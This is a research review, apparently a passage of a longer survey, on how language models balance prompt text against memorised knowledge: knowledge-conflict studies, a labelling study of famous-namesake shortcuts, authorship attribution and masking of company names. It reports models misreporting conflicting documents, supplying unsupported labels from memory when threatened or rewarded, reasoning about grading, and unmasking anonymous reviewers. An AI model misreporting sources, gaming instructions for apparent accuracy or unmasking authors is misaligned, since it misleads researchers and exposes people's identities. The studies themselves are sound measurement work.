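The relevance of the context had the most consistent effect. Contexts that named the entity in the question were significantly more persuasive than others for 95 to 100% of open questions and 83 to 100% of closed ones, depending on the model.

Adding a word such as "definitely" made contexts more persuasive for most closed questions but for few open ones. The effect was largest in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Negating a statement significantly changed its persuasion score for most questions, raising it for some and lowering it for others. Du and colleagues suggest that these results may partly reflect simple word associations, with "definitely" making "yes" more likely and "not" making "no" more likely.

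### Familiar conclusions and a famous name

A model can also accept a conclusion because it is familiar, even when the prompt does not support it. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, using pairs of statements. In one pair, the premise that George Bush was governor of Texas implies the conclusion that "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The researchers then replaced the premise with a random statement about the same names, such as that Bush resided in Texas, so the conclusion was still true but no longer followed from the premise.

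The correct answer to these altered questions was almost always no, although a random statement could occasionally support the conclusion. Three models were about twice as likely to say wrongly that the conclusion followed when they considered it true as when they did not (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). McKenna and colleagues treat a model's judgment that a statement is true as a sign that its training text contained the statement, but they did not search that text.

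The models also made more mistakes when the conclusion used a more common verb or phrase than the first statement. Accepting such conclusions is a shortcut that often works, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones and often imply them. For example, someone who sprints also runs. Because the shortcut depends on how common the wording is, it could mislead a model even if the names were obscure.

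A small 2026 experiment on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, tested how a famous name and the strength of the evidence together affect the model's answers. The model was given a description of a disease outbreak and a suspected source, and was asked whether the information justified public health action. The suspect was named either Mary Mallon, a near-miss spelling such as "Mallan", or an ordinary name. Mallon, known as Typhoid Mary, was a cook who carried typhoid without symptoms.

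Mallon's name made "yes" more likely, but the model still supported action more after positive laboratory results than after negative ones. Under Bayes' rule, a fixed prior would add the same amount to the log odds regardless of the results. Instead, the name had the largest effect when the laboratory result was positive and the smallest, sometimes almost none, when it was negative. The effect was also larger for a typhoid suspect who was a cook without symptoms, as Mallon was, than for one with symptoms.

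The name may also have changed how the model interpreted the question, since "public health action" could mean anything from further tests to quarantine. When asked to list suitable actions in the typhoid case, the model put isolating the cook first if the cook was named Mallon, regardless of the laboratory result, but did so for the other names only if the result was positive. The experiment used one model and one exceptionally distinctive name, so it cannot show how often this happens.

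### Whether newer models resist contrary text

Newer models usually accept a plain statement that contradicts their stored knowledge, but their behaviour varies greatly with the wording and the task.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3 and Ministral-3. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. In 17 of the models, the memorised capital was favoured over the one in the prompt clearly more often for countries with common names. Pythia-12B, for example, favoured the memorised capital 11% of the time for the least common tenth of countries and 75% of the time for the most common tenth.

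Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rarely mentioned countries well. Alternatively, their frequency measure comes from general word counts and may not match the training data. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the memorised capital less than 3% of the time for every group of countries, which left almost no room for a difference between groups.

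The researchers strengthened the evidence by replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the same false claim. Every model followed the text more often, with a median increase of 19 percentage points across six kinds of fact. Qwen3-32B went from 48% to 94%. Stating the bare claim twice was enough to make the Pythia models favour it at least 85% of the time, although repetition adds no new evidence. The study did not measure the effect of country frequency with the fluent passages, so it does not show whether stronger text reduces that effect.

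The wording of the question could matter more than either. Qwen3-14B never favoured the memorised capital in the standard question format, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. A result from a single prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model generally favours its memory or the text.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five stronger models on questions from PopQA. The contrary text was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one test, the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the false sentence came afterwards as a new source contradicting it. In a third test, on 100 questions, the prompt included an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge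 and a warning that the document might contain errors.

The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. In each cell, the first number is for the least popular third of entities (under about 375 monthly Wikipedia views) and the second for the most popular third (over about 2,890).

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
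| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 71.7 | 11.8 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 | 76.5 / 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 53.8 | 55.9 / 27.3 |

With the sentence alone, an entity's fame made almost no difference except in Llama 4. Models that had first given their own answer were more likely to keep it if the entity was famous, although this effect was negligible in Gemini. The instruction had the largest effect, and models told to use only the document almost always did so. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise concludes that the effects of a conflict between the prompt and a model's own knowledge depend on what knowledge the task requires.

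Models may resist false claims about famous entities partly because they know more facts that contradict those claims, as well as having a stronger prior. For example, one false sentence named John Farrow, who died in 1963, as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008. A model that knows these dates could spot the error. The models were not always right when they kept their own answers, since their accuracy without any document ranged from 40% to 62%.

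Models can misreport a document that conflicts with what they have learned, even when their only task is to report its contents. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet faithfully reported 66.7% of conflicting documents, 32.3 percentage points less than for documents that agreed with what it had learned. When it reasoned first, it faithfully reported only 10.3% of the conflicting documents and often treated them as parody or thought experiments.

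### Familiar names in complete documents

Familiarity can also affect how well a model reasons from a document that contains everything it needs. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones while keeping the logic the same. For example, if a document gave a total of 14 casualties, the invented numbers of dead and injured had to add up to the invented total.

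All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers had changed. Only 1.0 to 3.2% of their wrong answers on these invented versions matched the real-world answer, so their trouble with the unfamiliar documents rarely came from copying a remembered fact. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 95.7% to 92.3%.

Models may do better on real documents partly because they can recall the right answer or confirm it from memory. This would explain why the drop was smaller and less consistent on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same. Only three models did significantly worse on those questions. Invented names may also be harder to keep track of.

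Replacing only some of the entities created a knowledge conflict, because real names then appeared alongside false facts. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities approached 50%, then partly recovered as the documents became fully invented. A mixture of real and invented details therefore seems harder for models than a consistent fiction. Increasing the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, the model used for this test, did not remove the gap between real and invented documents.

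### When a model should trust the document

A model should not follow the text in its prompt when the text is wrong and the model can answer correctly without it. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) gave models questions with correct or altered facts from Wikidata. When the facts were wrong, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it could answer unaided, and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) only 12.0%. Llama gave no answer to most of these questions and a wrong answer to about 20%.

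Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed rule can work everywhere. They apply the odds form of Bayes' rule to the two sources, with the share of documents that are right as part of the prior. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point. A system that always follows the document will average 0.8 points if 90% of documents are right, but −0.4 if only 30% are. For any rule that ignores this share, which they call *π*, the average score is a straight line:

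*S*(*π*) = *π* *S*(1) + (1 − *π*) *S*(0)

where *S*(1) is the score when all documents are right and *S*(0) the score when all are wrong. A system that knows *π* can switch to whichever rule is better for those documents.

The size of a text's effect on a model does not show whether the text or the model's own answer is right. AdaCAD, a decoding method, gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions, which is closely related to the persuasion score. With Llama, it gave wrong documents nearly the same average weight whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On the questions Llama could answer unaided, AdaCAD raised the share of wrong answers from about 20% to 70%.

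Pham Van and Tran instead had the models write down what they had stored about each fact, and trained a small network to estimate how reliable these notes were. With the notes, Qwen correctly answered 67.0% of the questions whose answers it had stored, despite the wrong documents, and Llama 32.2%. The full system, which also takes *π* as a setting, outperformed the best existing method at every mixture of right and wrong documents. But the researchers gave it the true value of *π*, which a user would have to estimate. The gains also disappeared when the model lacked the relevant knowledge, so the method can do little for entities a model has stored almost nothing about.

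## Labelling texts that contradict or omit known facts

Researchers increasingly use language models to label large collections of text, for example to record the occupation of each person in a set of news reports. If a report omits someone's occupation, a model could supply it from stored knowledge about that person, which Wang and Song (2026) call a memory shortcut in *When the Text Is Silent*. They tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on short texts about people with famous names. All three models followed the text when it contradicted their stored knowledge about the famous person. When a text omitted a fact, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes supplied it from memory, but the other two did not.

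### True labels and supported labels

One of the texts was "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". The models had to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country of residence and gender, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. If the text gave too little information, they were supposed to choose "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna chose entertainment as the occupation and explained that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer".

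The singer Sheryl Crow is an entertainer, but a text about her long walks and vegetable garden gives no evidence for that label. A text can also support a label that is false of the person it describes.

| Label | What the text describes | True of the singer? | Supported by the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainer | Her concert tour | Yes | Yes |
| Plumber | Her plumbing business | No | Yes |
| Entertainer | Only her garden | Yes | No |
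| Plumber | Only her garden | No | No |

Labels that are true but unsupported by the text can still distort a study's results. Suppose a researcher uses a language model to measure how often newspapers mention women's occupations. If the model filled in occupations from memory, it would inflate the figure for celebrities but not for women absent from its training data, so newspapers would seem to treat the two groups more differently than they do.

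### How the test works

Wang and Song took the 1,000 biographies with the most page views on English Wikipedia between October 2025 and October 2026. They removed five that were not about individuals, such as a duo and a dynasty, which left 995 public figures. They got each figure's real occupation, country, age and gender from Wikidata.

The researchers paired each figure with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and an unrelated synthetic name that matched the figure's region and gender. For Sheryl Crow, these might be Sheryl Hayes, Megan Crow, Sheryl Crew and Dana Whitlock. The researchers dropped control names that belonged to other well-known people. Within each group, the texts were identical except for the name, so any consistent difference in the labels must come from the name.

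Each group had four versions of the text:

- In the explicit conflict, the text stated facts that were wrong for the famous person, such as being a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg.
- In the implicit conflict, it gave the same facts as clues, such as a birth year and a job repairing pipes.
- In the version with missing evidence, it mentioned only things like hobbies.
- In the consistent version, it stated the famous person's real attributes.

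*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) similarly compares a text that contains the answer with one that lacks the key information. A correct answer without that information may come from stored knowledge or a lucky guess. Control names help to separate the two, because a guess based on the text alone would be just as likely for a synthetic name.

Before collecting any data, Wang and Song set aside 695 of the 995 figures. They looked for patterns in the other 300, wrote down ten predictions for each model, and then tested those predictions once on the held-out figures. This guards against mistaking a chance pattern for a real one. With 30 predictions, the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two false alarms even if no real patterns existed, so they also applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. Their headline results pool both sets, including the 300 figures that suggested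 the predictions, so the results from the held-out set alone are fairer estimates.

In a preliminary test, Claude recognised 92.7% of the famous people, Gemini 98.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna 98.5%. For the people they recognised, all three models gave the right occupation more than 91% of the time and the right age bracket at least 97% of the time. They were less accurate on country of residence, at about 87%, partly because many celebrities live outside the country of their birth or citizenship.

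### What the models did when evidence was missing

In the main test, no model chose a remembered label that contradicted the text. All three labelled at least 99.9% of occupations correctly when the text stated them. Claude's accuracy fell to 93.9% when the text gave only clues, but its wrong answers did not match the famous person's occupation, so they probably came from misreading the clues.

When the text omitted the facts, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the famous person's real attributes more often if the text used that person's name than if it used a synthetic name. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

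| Attribute | All 995 figures | Held-out figures |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 13.8 |
| Country | 6.8 | 6.2 |

The rate for synthetic names was zero, so these figures are also the shortcut rates. Names that shared only a first name or surname with the celebrity produced no unsupported labels, and names that differed from the celebrity's by one edit produced them about 1% of the time. The model was therefore responding to the particular person and not to the nationality or age the name suggested.

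Wang and Song also report that the shortcut occurred only for people GPT-5.6 Luna had recognised. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the comparison included only 14 unrecognised people. If the model had used the shortcut for them as often as for the others (17.2%), the chance of seeing no cases would still have been about 7% (0.828¹⁴).

Claude and Gemini chose "cannot determine" every time for these three attributes. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 995 figures, this puts the rate of any other answer below about 0.3%, far below the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna. The limit applies only to texts like these, which were one or two sentences long. Each prompt ran only once.

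Of these unsupported labels from GPT-5.6 Luna, 359 could be checked against Wikidata, and 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous namesake. A researcher who checked them against a database would find only five mistakes, although the text supported none of the 359. Comparing the labels with those of human coders might not help either, because people also use what they know. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which human coders relied on party names when judging political statements.

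Some of these labels may come from how the model interpreted the instructions, which let it use anything the text "clearly implies". Someone might argue that the name Sheryl Crow clearly implies the singer, which is a reasonable belief about the world because most texts that mention the name probably do mean her. Wang and Song reject this reading because the task is to label what the text supports, and a name by itself does not describe anyone's work.

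A first name is often a clue to gender. All three models frequently inferred gender from the name alone, for both synthetic and famous names, even though the correct label was "cannot determine". Wang and Song therefore left gender out of their main measure.

### Threats and rewards

The researchers repeated the test with one of three sentences added to the instructions. They threatened that experts would check the labels and that the project would drop inaccurate annotators, offered a bonus as a reward for every label other than "cannot determine", or asked the model to work as fast as possible. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often GPT-5.6 Luna supplied remembered labels for famous names than for synthetic ones.

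| Added sentence | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work fast | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Threat | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Reward | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

For occupation, the threat added 8.7 points and the reward 12.4. Both effects held up on the held-out figures, at 8.7 and 14.2 points.

The effect of the reward is unsurprising, since it is offered for avoiding the label that the main instructions require. The effect of the threat is more interesting because the threat concerns only accuracy. If a model takes accuracy to mean truth about the world, the threat encourages it to name Sheryl Crow's occupation, much as ordinary test scoring encourages guessing. But experts following the same instructions would have chosen "cannot determine", so the threat made the labels less accurate.

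It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol, the flagship model of the same family, sometimes reasons about how it will be graded, but its measurements of this do not cover Luna.

Fact-checking would also have missed most of the additional shortcuts, because about 97.5% of the unsupported labels were true of the namesake under both the threat and the reward. Claude and Gemini hardly changed, and their results for famous and synthetic names differed by at most 0.1 points. When the text contradicted memory, the shortcut rate stayed below 0.1% for all three models, regardless of the added sentence.

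The threat and the reward also affected gender labels for ordinary names. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly declined to label gender 67.7% of the time under the standard instructions, 49.8% under the threat and 51.2% under the reward. Claude, by contrast, declined more often under the reward (92.9%, up from 86.3%).

### Ratings of job applicants

Wang and Song then presented the texts as notes about job applicants and asked the models to rate each applicant's suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10, based only on the note. Some notes gave the applicant's occupation, age, location and income, while others mentioned only pastimes, such as baking bread.

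With the thin notes, a famous name raised the average rating by 0.28 points in Gemini and 0.22 in GPT-5.6 Luna. The held-out figures confirmed the Gemini result, with an increase of 0.30, but not the GPT-5.6 Luna result. GPT-5.6 Luna's increase was 0.36 points in the exploration set but only 0.15 in the held-out set, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude gave almost every applicant a 5, whatever the name.

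These increases are small on a ten-point scale, but Gemini's is notable because its average for unknown applicants was 1.08, close to the lowest possible score. The average does not show whether many celebrities gained a little or a few gained a lot. Gemini never assigned an applicant the occupation or age of the celebrity with the same name. A famous name can therefore influence a rating even when it has no visible effect on the model's other labels.

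GPT-5.6 Luna used the shortcut less often here than in the plain labelling task. A famous name raised the rate of remembered occupations by 4.4 percentage points and the rate of remembered ages by 2.9. The reason for the difference is unclear because both the notes and the surrounding instructions changed between the two tasks.

In other notes, the applicant had an ordinary name but had once briefly met a celebrity at an airport. Mentioning this meeting raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating by 0.19 points when the note was thin and lowered it by 0.25 when the note was detailed. It also raised the model's estimate of the applicant's income, even though the detailed notes stated that the income was modest. The comparison notes had no extra sentence, so the researchers would also need notes about meeting somebody unknown to show that the celebrity's fame mattered, rather than just the odd anecdote.

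### Two safeguards and their costs

Two simple changes eliminated GPT-5.6 Luna's shortcuts for occupation, age and country. The first, a namesake reminder, told the model that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The second, name masking, replaced the name with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]". Both also stopped the model from assigning remembered occupations to job applicants. When the text did state an occupation, age or country, accuracy stayed at 99% or higher.

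The costs appeared mainly in the gender labels. The table shows accuracy on texts where pronouns indicated the person's gender.

| Model | No safeguard | Namesake reminder | Name masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.8% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.9% | 77.7% | 100% |

Wang and Song attribute GPT-5.6 Luna's drop in accuracy under the reminder to excessive caution, because the model more often declined to label gender. But refusals rose only from 8.0% to 11.2%, while accuracy fell by 8.2 points. If both figures describe the same texts, wrong labels must have risen from about 6% to 11%, and caution cannot explain that increase.

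The reminder also gives the model new information, which may be false in ordinary use. In a newspaper archive, for example, a Sheryl Crow mentioned in an article will usually be the singer. Telling the model that names do not count as evidence would avoid this problem, but the study did not test this.

Masking names introduces no such claim, and it improved the gender labels because it left only the pronouns as evidence. But it needs software that finds every name, and it is useless if the task depends on who the person is. It can also remove information a researcher wants, such as what a name suggests about someone's background.

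Other details may also reveal the hidden name. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), which describes a way of replacing names with codes before a model analyses data, gives the example of a gene mutated in 42% of colorectal cancers, a figure that is enough to identify it as KRAS. Most of the texts about hobbies contained no details this distinctive, which made them an easy test for masking. A real article about Crow might mention her songs, which could identify her even if her name were masked.

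Wang and Song also propose labelling each text twice, once with the name and once with it masked, and using the masked label when the two disagree. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. But the rule always gives the same label as masking alone, because the two labels are identical whenever they don't disagree. Labelling both versions is useful because it shows how often names affect the results. The labels disagreed for 12.5% of texts with GPT-5.6 Luna, 6.3% with Claude and 1.6% with Gemini.

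### What the study shows about frequency

The study compares famous people with people the models had probably never read about, so it shows that knowing a person can matter. It provides much less evidence about how the shortcut changes with the number of mentions, because all 995 famous people are among the most viewed on Wikipedia, and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 99.1% of even the least viewed third.

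Within this group, the shortcut rates for occupation differed by 6.0 points between the thirds with the most and fewest page views, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only about 330 people in each third and rates near 17%, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 6 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Page views are also only a rough guide to mention counts among the very famous, as the results of Mozafari and colleagues show. The page-view period does not match the dates of the training data either. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, so anything written about a person in the last three months of the page-view period came too late for the model's training. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind gives the model a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 and notes that its knowledge of some subjects may end in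 January 2025.

How attention was spread over time mattered much more. GPT-5.6 Luna's shortcut rate for occupation was 30.7 points for people who drew sustained attention, 18.0 for those who drew it intermittently and 7.3 for those who drew it in a single-month spike. The gap between sustained attention and a single-month spike was 23.4 points (95% interval 15.7 to 31.7).

People who attract readers all year have probably been in the news for longer, so the training text may mention them more often and in more contexts, which would strengthen the link between their names and their occupations. But Wang and Song did not count mentions or include this comparison in the predictions they tested on the held-out figures.

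Differences in profession could account for part of the gap. The shortcut rate was 26.5 points for musicians and 23.6 for politicians, but 13.9 for people in film and television. If film actors are more likely to have a brief spike, for example when a series comes out, the comparison would partly reflect their profession. Some people with a brief spike may also be known for a single event and have no occupation that the model strongly associates with them.

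### Why older and smaller models gave different results

Earlier models followed contradictory text less reliably. *HalluLens* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which models often answered from common knowledge when a passage contradicted it. They also tended to answer confidently when the passage did not contain the answer.

Greater size does not explain the improvement, since larger models favoured memorised answers more often among the open models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested (rank correlation 0.53), partly because the smallest models had stored few of the facts. The additional training that turns a base model into an assistant had mixed effects. It reduced the rate of memorised answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

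The difference in instructions is a more likely explanation. Fouilhé and colleagues did not tell the models whether to use the false capital in the prompt or the one learned in training, whereas Wang and Song told the models to use only the text. The models that Jeripity Venkata tested almost always followed an instruction similar to Wang and Song's.

The conflict was also easier to resolve. There is only one Poland, so a claim that London is its capital contradicts a known fact. But a text about a Winnipeg plumber called Sheryl Crow could describe another woman with the same name, so a model can treat it as true without contradicting anything it has stored about the singer. The result therefore does not show that these models would treat a false statement as true if it were clearly about the singer.

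Wang and Song also used a less sensitive measure. They recorded only the final label, so they would have missed the smaller shifts in probability that susceptibility scores capture.

It is harder to explain why only GPT-5.6 Luna filled in missing facts. Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in its family, but the other two models are also built for speed or low cost. OpenAI's finding that its larger models tend to make fewer factual errors does not explain the difference either, because these labels were factually correct. Gemini recognised slightly more of the celebrities than Luna did, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why it didn't fill in the missing facts.

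Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly more wrong answers than its predecessor in a test of factual questions described in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), so a general reluctance to guess does not explain Claude's results either. Wang and Song did not test the larger GPT-5.6 models, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.6 Luna's shortcut comes from its size or from how OpenAI trained the whole family.

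## Guessing authors and judging firms, scholars and diagnoses

The right answer in the labelling tests never depended on who the named person was, but in author guessing the answer is a name, and a model without a list of candidates can draw it only from what it learned in training. The evidence is the text's style and subject, and a sensible prior gives more weight to prolific writers because they wrote more of the texts in circulation.

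A large body of known work also makes a writer's style easier to recognise. A model that names a famous writer may therefore have recognised the style, or it may have fallen back on its prior for famous names.

Researchers can remove the influence of the prior by choosing the candidates and treating them as equally likely. Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, gave Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) one sample from each of ten authors. They used the model to calculate the probability of an unsigned text following each sample, then chose the author whose sample gave the highest probability. The method reached 85% accuracy on film reviews and blog posts, where chance is 10%.

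In one example with two candidate authors, the log probability of the unsigned review was −958.41 for one author and −964.51 for the other. If these are natural logarithms, the difference of 6.1 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 450 to 1 in favor of the first author. The second would be the more probable author only if they had been more than about 450 times as likely as the first before the text was considered.

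### Tests that writers ran on themselves

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave chatbots several unpublished texts and asked who wrote them. The shortest was 125 words from a draft column about the Ukrainian television series *Servant of the People*. The table shows the answers published in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*.

| Text by Piper | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
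|---|---|---|---|
| Column | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel | Piper | K.J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay | Piper | Piper | Not reported |

Piper used a private mode without stored memory, and got the same answer for the column through Anthropic's API and on a friend's computer. A reader who repeated the test kept getting Alexander and Yglesias until they deleted a list of favourite writers from their account settings, after which Claude named Piper. The list had apparently changed the model's prior.

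Claude failed to identify friends of Piper from their writing when they publish little under their own names. Given one friend's messages, it guessed Piper and another member of the same chat group with an online presence. Piper attributes this to friends picking up each other's habits of style. Applying Bayes' rule would lead to the same error if two people write alike and the model has read only one of them.

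The blogger dynomight asked ten chat models who had written a post that was not yet online. Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly. Five others guessed Scott Alexander, a much better-known blogger, and the remaining three each named a different writer. In a second run, the prompt said the author was not Alexander. The results of this run are from memory because dynomight did not save them. Claude was still right, Kimi answered "A", and the others were still wrong. Several guessed Alexander again, and some switched to other bloggers.

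Ruling out Alexander did not lead most of these models to identify the author from the post's style, as it should have if a strong prior for Alexander had been the only obstacle. They probably could not recognise the style at all. A base version of Llama 3.1, without chat training, did better. Given the post followed by "Author:", it produced "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", a spelling the blog had once used on its subscription form.

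Both writers tested a handful of texts they had picked themselves, mostly with one answer per model, and neither counted failures over a fixed set. People are also more likely to publish a surprising success than a failure. Five wrong guesses of "Scott Alexander" cannot show that models overuse the name, because that depends on how often the guess is right when a model makes it.

### Accuracy by prominence

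Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, published in November 2026 as *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. They gave five models 18,677 human-written texts, with no web access and no list of candidate authors. The texts had either never been public or had appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, where random guessing would almost never succeed.

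Accuracy rose steeply with the author's prominence. The table shows the results for short stories and novel excerpts, grouped by how many ratings the author's books have on the book review site Goodreads.

| Author's Goodreads ratings | Stories | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 71 | 4% | 0% |
| Under 100 | 39 | 18% | 3% |
| 100 to 999 | 34 | 24% | 9% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 28 | 50% | 21% |
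| 10,000 to 100,000 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Over 100,000 | 24 | 100% | 96% |

On Reddit, Fable identified who wrote 2% of comments from accounts with no activity in the same forum over twelve months, and 69% from accounts with more than 500 posts and comments. A preference for famous names cannot produce these results by itself, because the model still has to pick the right famous name.

Subject matter accounts for part of the success. For 34 research papers on language processing, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. These figures are not exactly comparable, because with the shorter inputs the researchers asked who works on the topic, not who wrote the paper. The subject helped much less with peer reviews, where Opus named the reviewer 2.0% of the time from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper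 and 28.4% from the review itself. Some reviewers gave an obvious clue by citing their own work. Fable named 80% of these reviewers and 17% of the others.

Desai and colleagues also counted how often each conference reviewer's name appeared in Dolma near the name of a major machine-learning conference. This count correlated at 0.31 with how often Fable identified the reviewer, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers the reviewer had written and 0.11 for citations. Fable's training text is not public, so the Dolma count is only a proxy for how often the names appear in it.

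Asking a model how familiar a name is gave a better prediction. Opus identified 56% of stories by authors it rated as familiar and 0.7% of the rest. But ratings from Gemini 4 Argon separated the stories Opus could identify from those it could not just as well as Opus's own ratings did. The ratings may measure how well known a writer is in general. Li and Shi found much the same when they asked models which names they recognised better.

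Reasoning helped most with writers who were slightly familiar to a model. Raising Fable's effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its accuracy from 8% to 38% on the Reddit accounts it rated "a little familiar", a group of only 19, and from 88% to 89% on those it rated very familiar. Recall of rare and popular facts followed a similar pattern.

Famous people's quotations are also easier to attribute, but attributing them tests memory for particular sentences more than recognition of a style. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could attribute 7,964 quotes. Accuracy rose with the number of Google results for the author's name, and the best models scored about 25 to 27%. The researchers had matched Black and white, male and female authors on this measure of fame, yet the models still did better on white authors,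 especially white men. The number of search results evidently misses something that makes an author's words easier to recall, possibly how often other texts repeat the quote together with the author's name.

### Whom the wrong guesses favour

Overuse of famous authors' names would appear in a model's wrong guesses, so high accuracy on those authors does not show whether it happens. Repeated runs provide some evidence. Desai and colleagues asked Fable five times who wrote each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same answer every time for 404 comments, and 310 of those answers were right. The other 94 comments got the same wrong name in every run, but they were only 12% of the 784 comments that Fable always got wrong. Fable therefore did not fall back on one fixed name for most comments, although it could have been switching between a few prominent accounts.

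The pattern is clearer when the author is another language model. The researchers collected about 75 texts from each of 34 models and asked five models which company had developed the model that wrote each one. OpenAI and Anthropic models wrote 24% of the texts, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named one of these two companies 99% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 93% of the time. Fable did so 54% of the time. Fable was right in 39% of the cases where it named OpenAI, 51% where it named Anthropic, and 79% where it named one of the eight companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

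The models gave the prominent answers more often than this test's base rates justified, but the test gave equal weight to every model that wrote the texts. If widely used models produce more of the AI-written text that people encounter, these guesses would be correct more often outside the test.

Some of Fable's mistakes also have a basis in the text, which can resemble the output of another company's model. Fable recognised 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but none by the later Kimi K3, nearly all of which it attributed to Claude. According to a US government advisory, Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs. A separate comparison of common words, punctuation and formatting also placed K3 closest to a Claude model. Such resemblance cannot explain why DeepSeek named OpenAI or Anthropic as the source of almost everything.

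Obscure authors can attract wrong guesses too. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to recognise particular novelists. George Gissing was one of the two authors to whom each model most often misattributed other people's writing, although he was the sixth least famous in the set, judged by the length of his Wikipedia article. The study suggests that less famous authors with less distinctive vocabularies are more likely to attract such errors, though other factors clearly matter. Fine-tuning on the candidates' writing may have made these models less reliant on fame than a chatbot with no list to choose from.

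### Company names in news headlines

Replacing a company's name can also show whether the name affects a model's judgment of the company. Glasserman and Lin (2023) used an early form of name masking in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. They gave GPT-3.5 headlines about listed companies and asked whether each was good or bad news for the share price, then repeated the test with "Blahblahblah" in place of the names of the company and its best-known products.

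They scored the answers by simulating a strategy that bought shares after good news, bet against them after bad news and held each position for about a day. One set of headlines covered 6,723 companies of all sizes, and the other covered 678 large companies from the S&P 500 index. The table gives average daily returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, before trading costs.

| Companies | Period | With names | Without names | *p*-value |
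|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| All sizes | October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| S&P 500 | January 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| S&P 500 | October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

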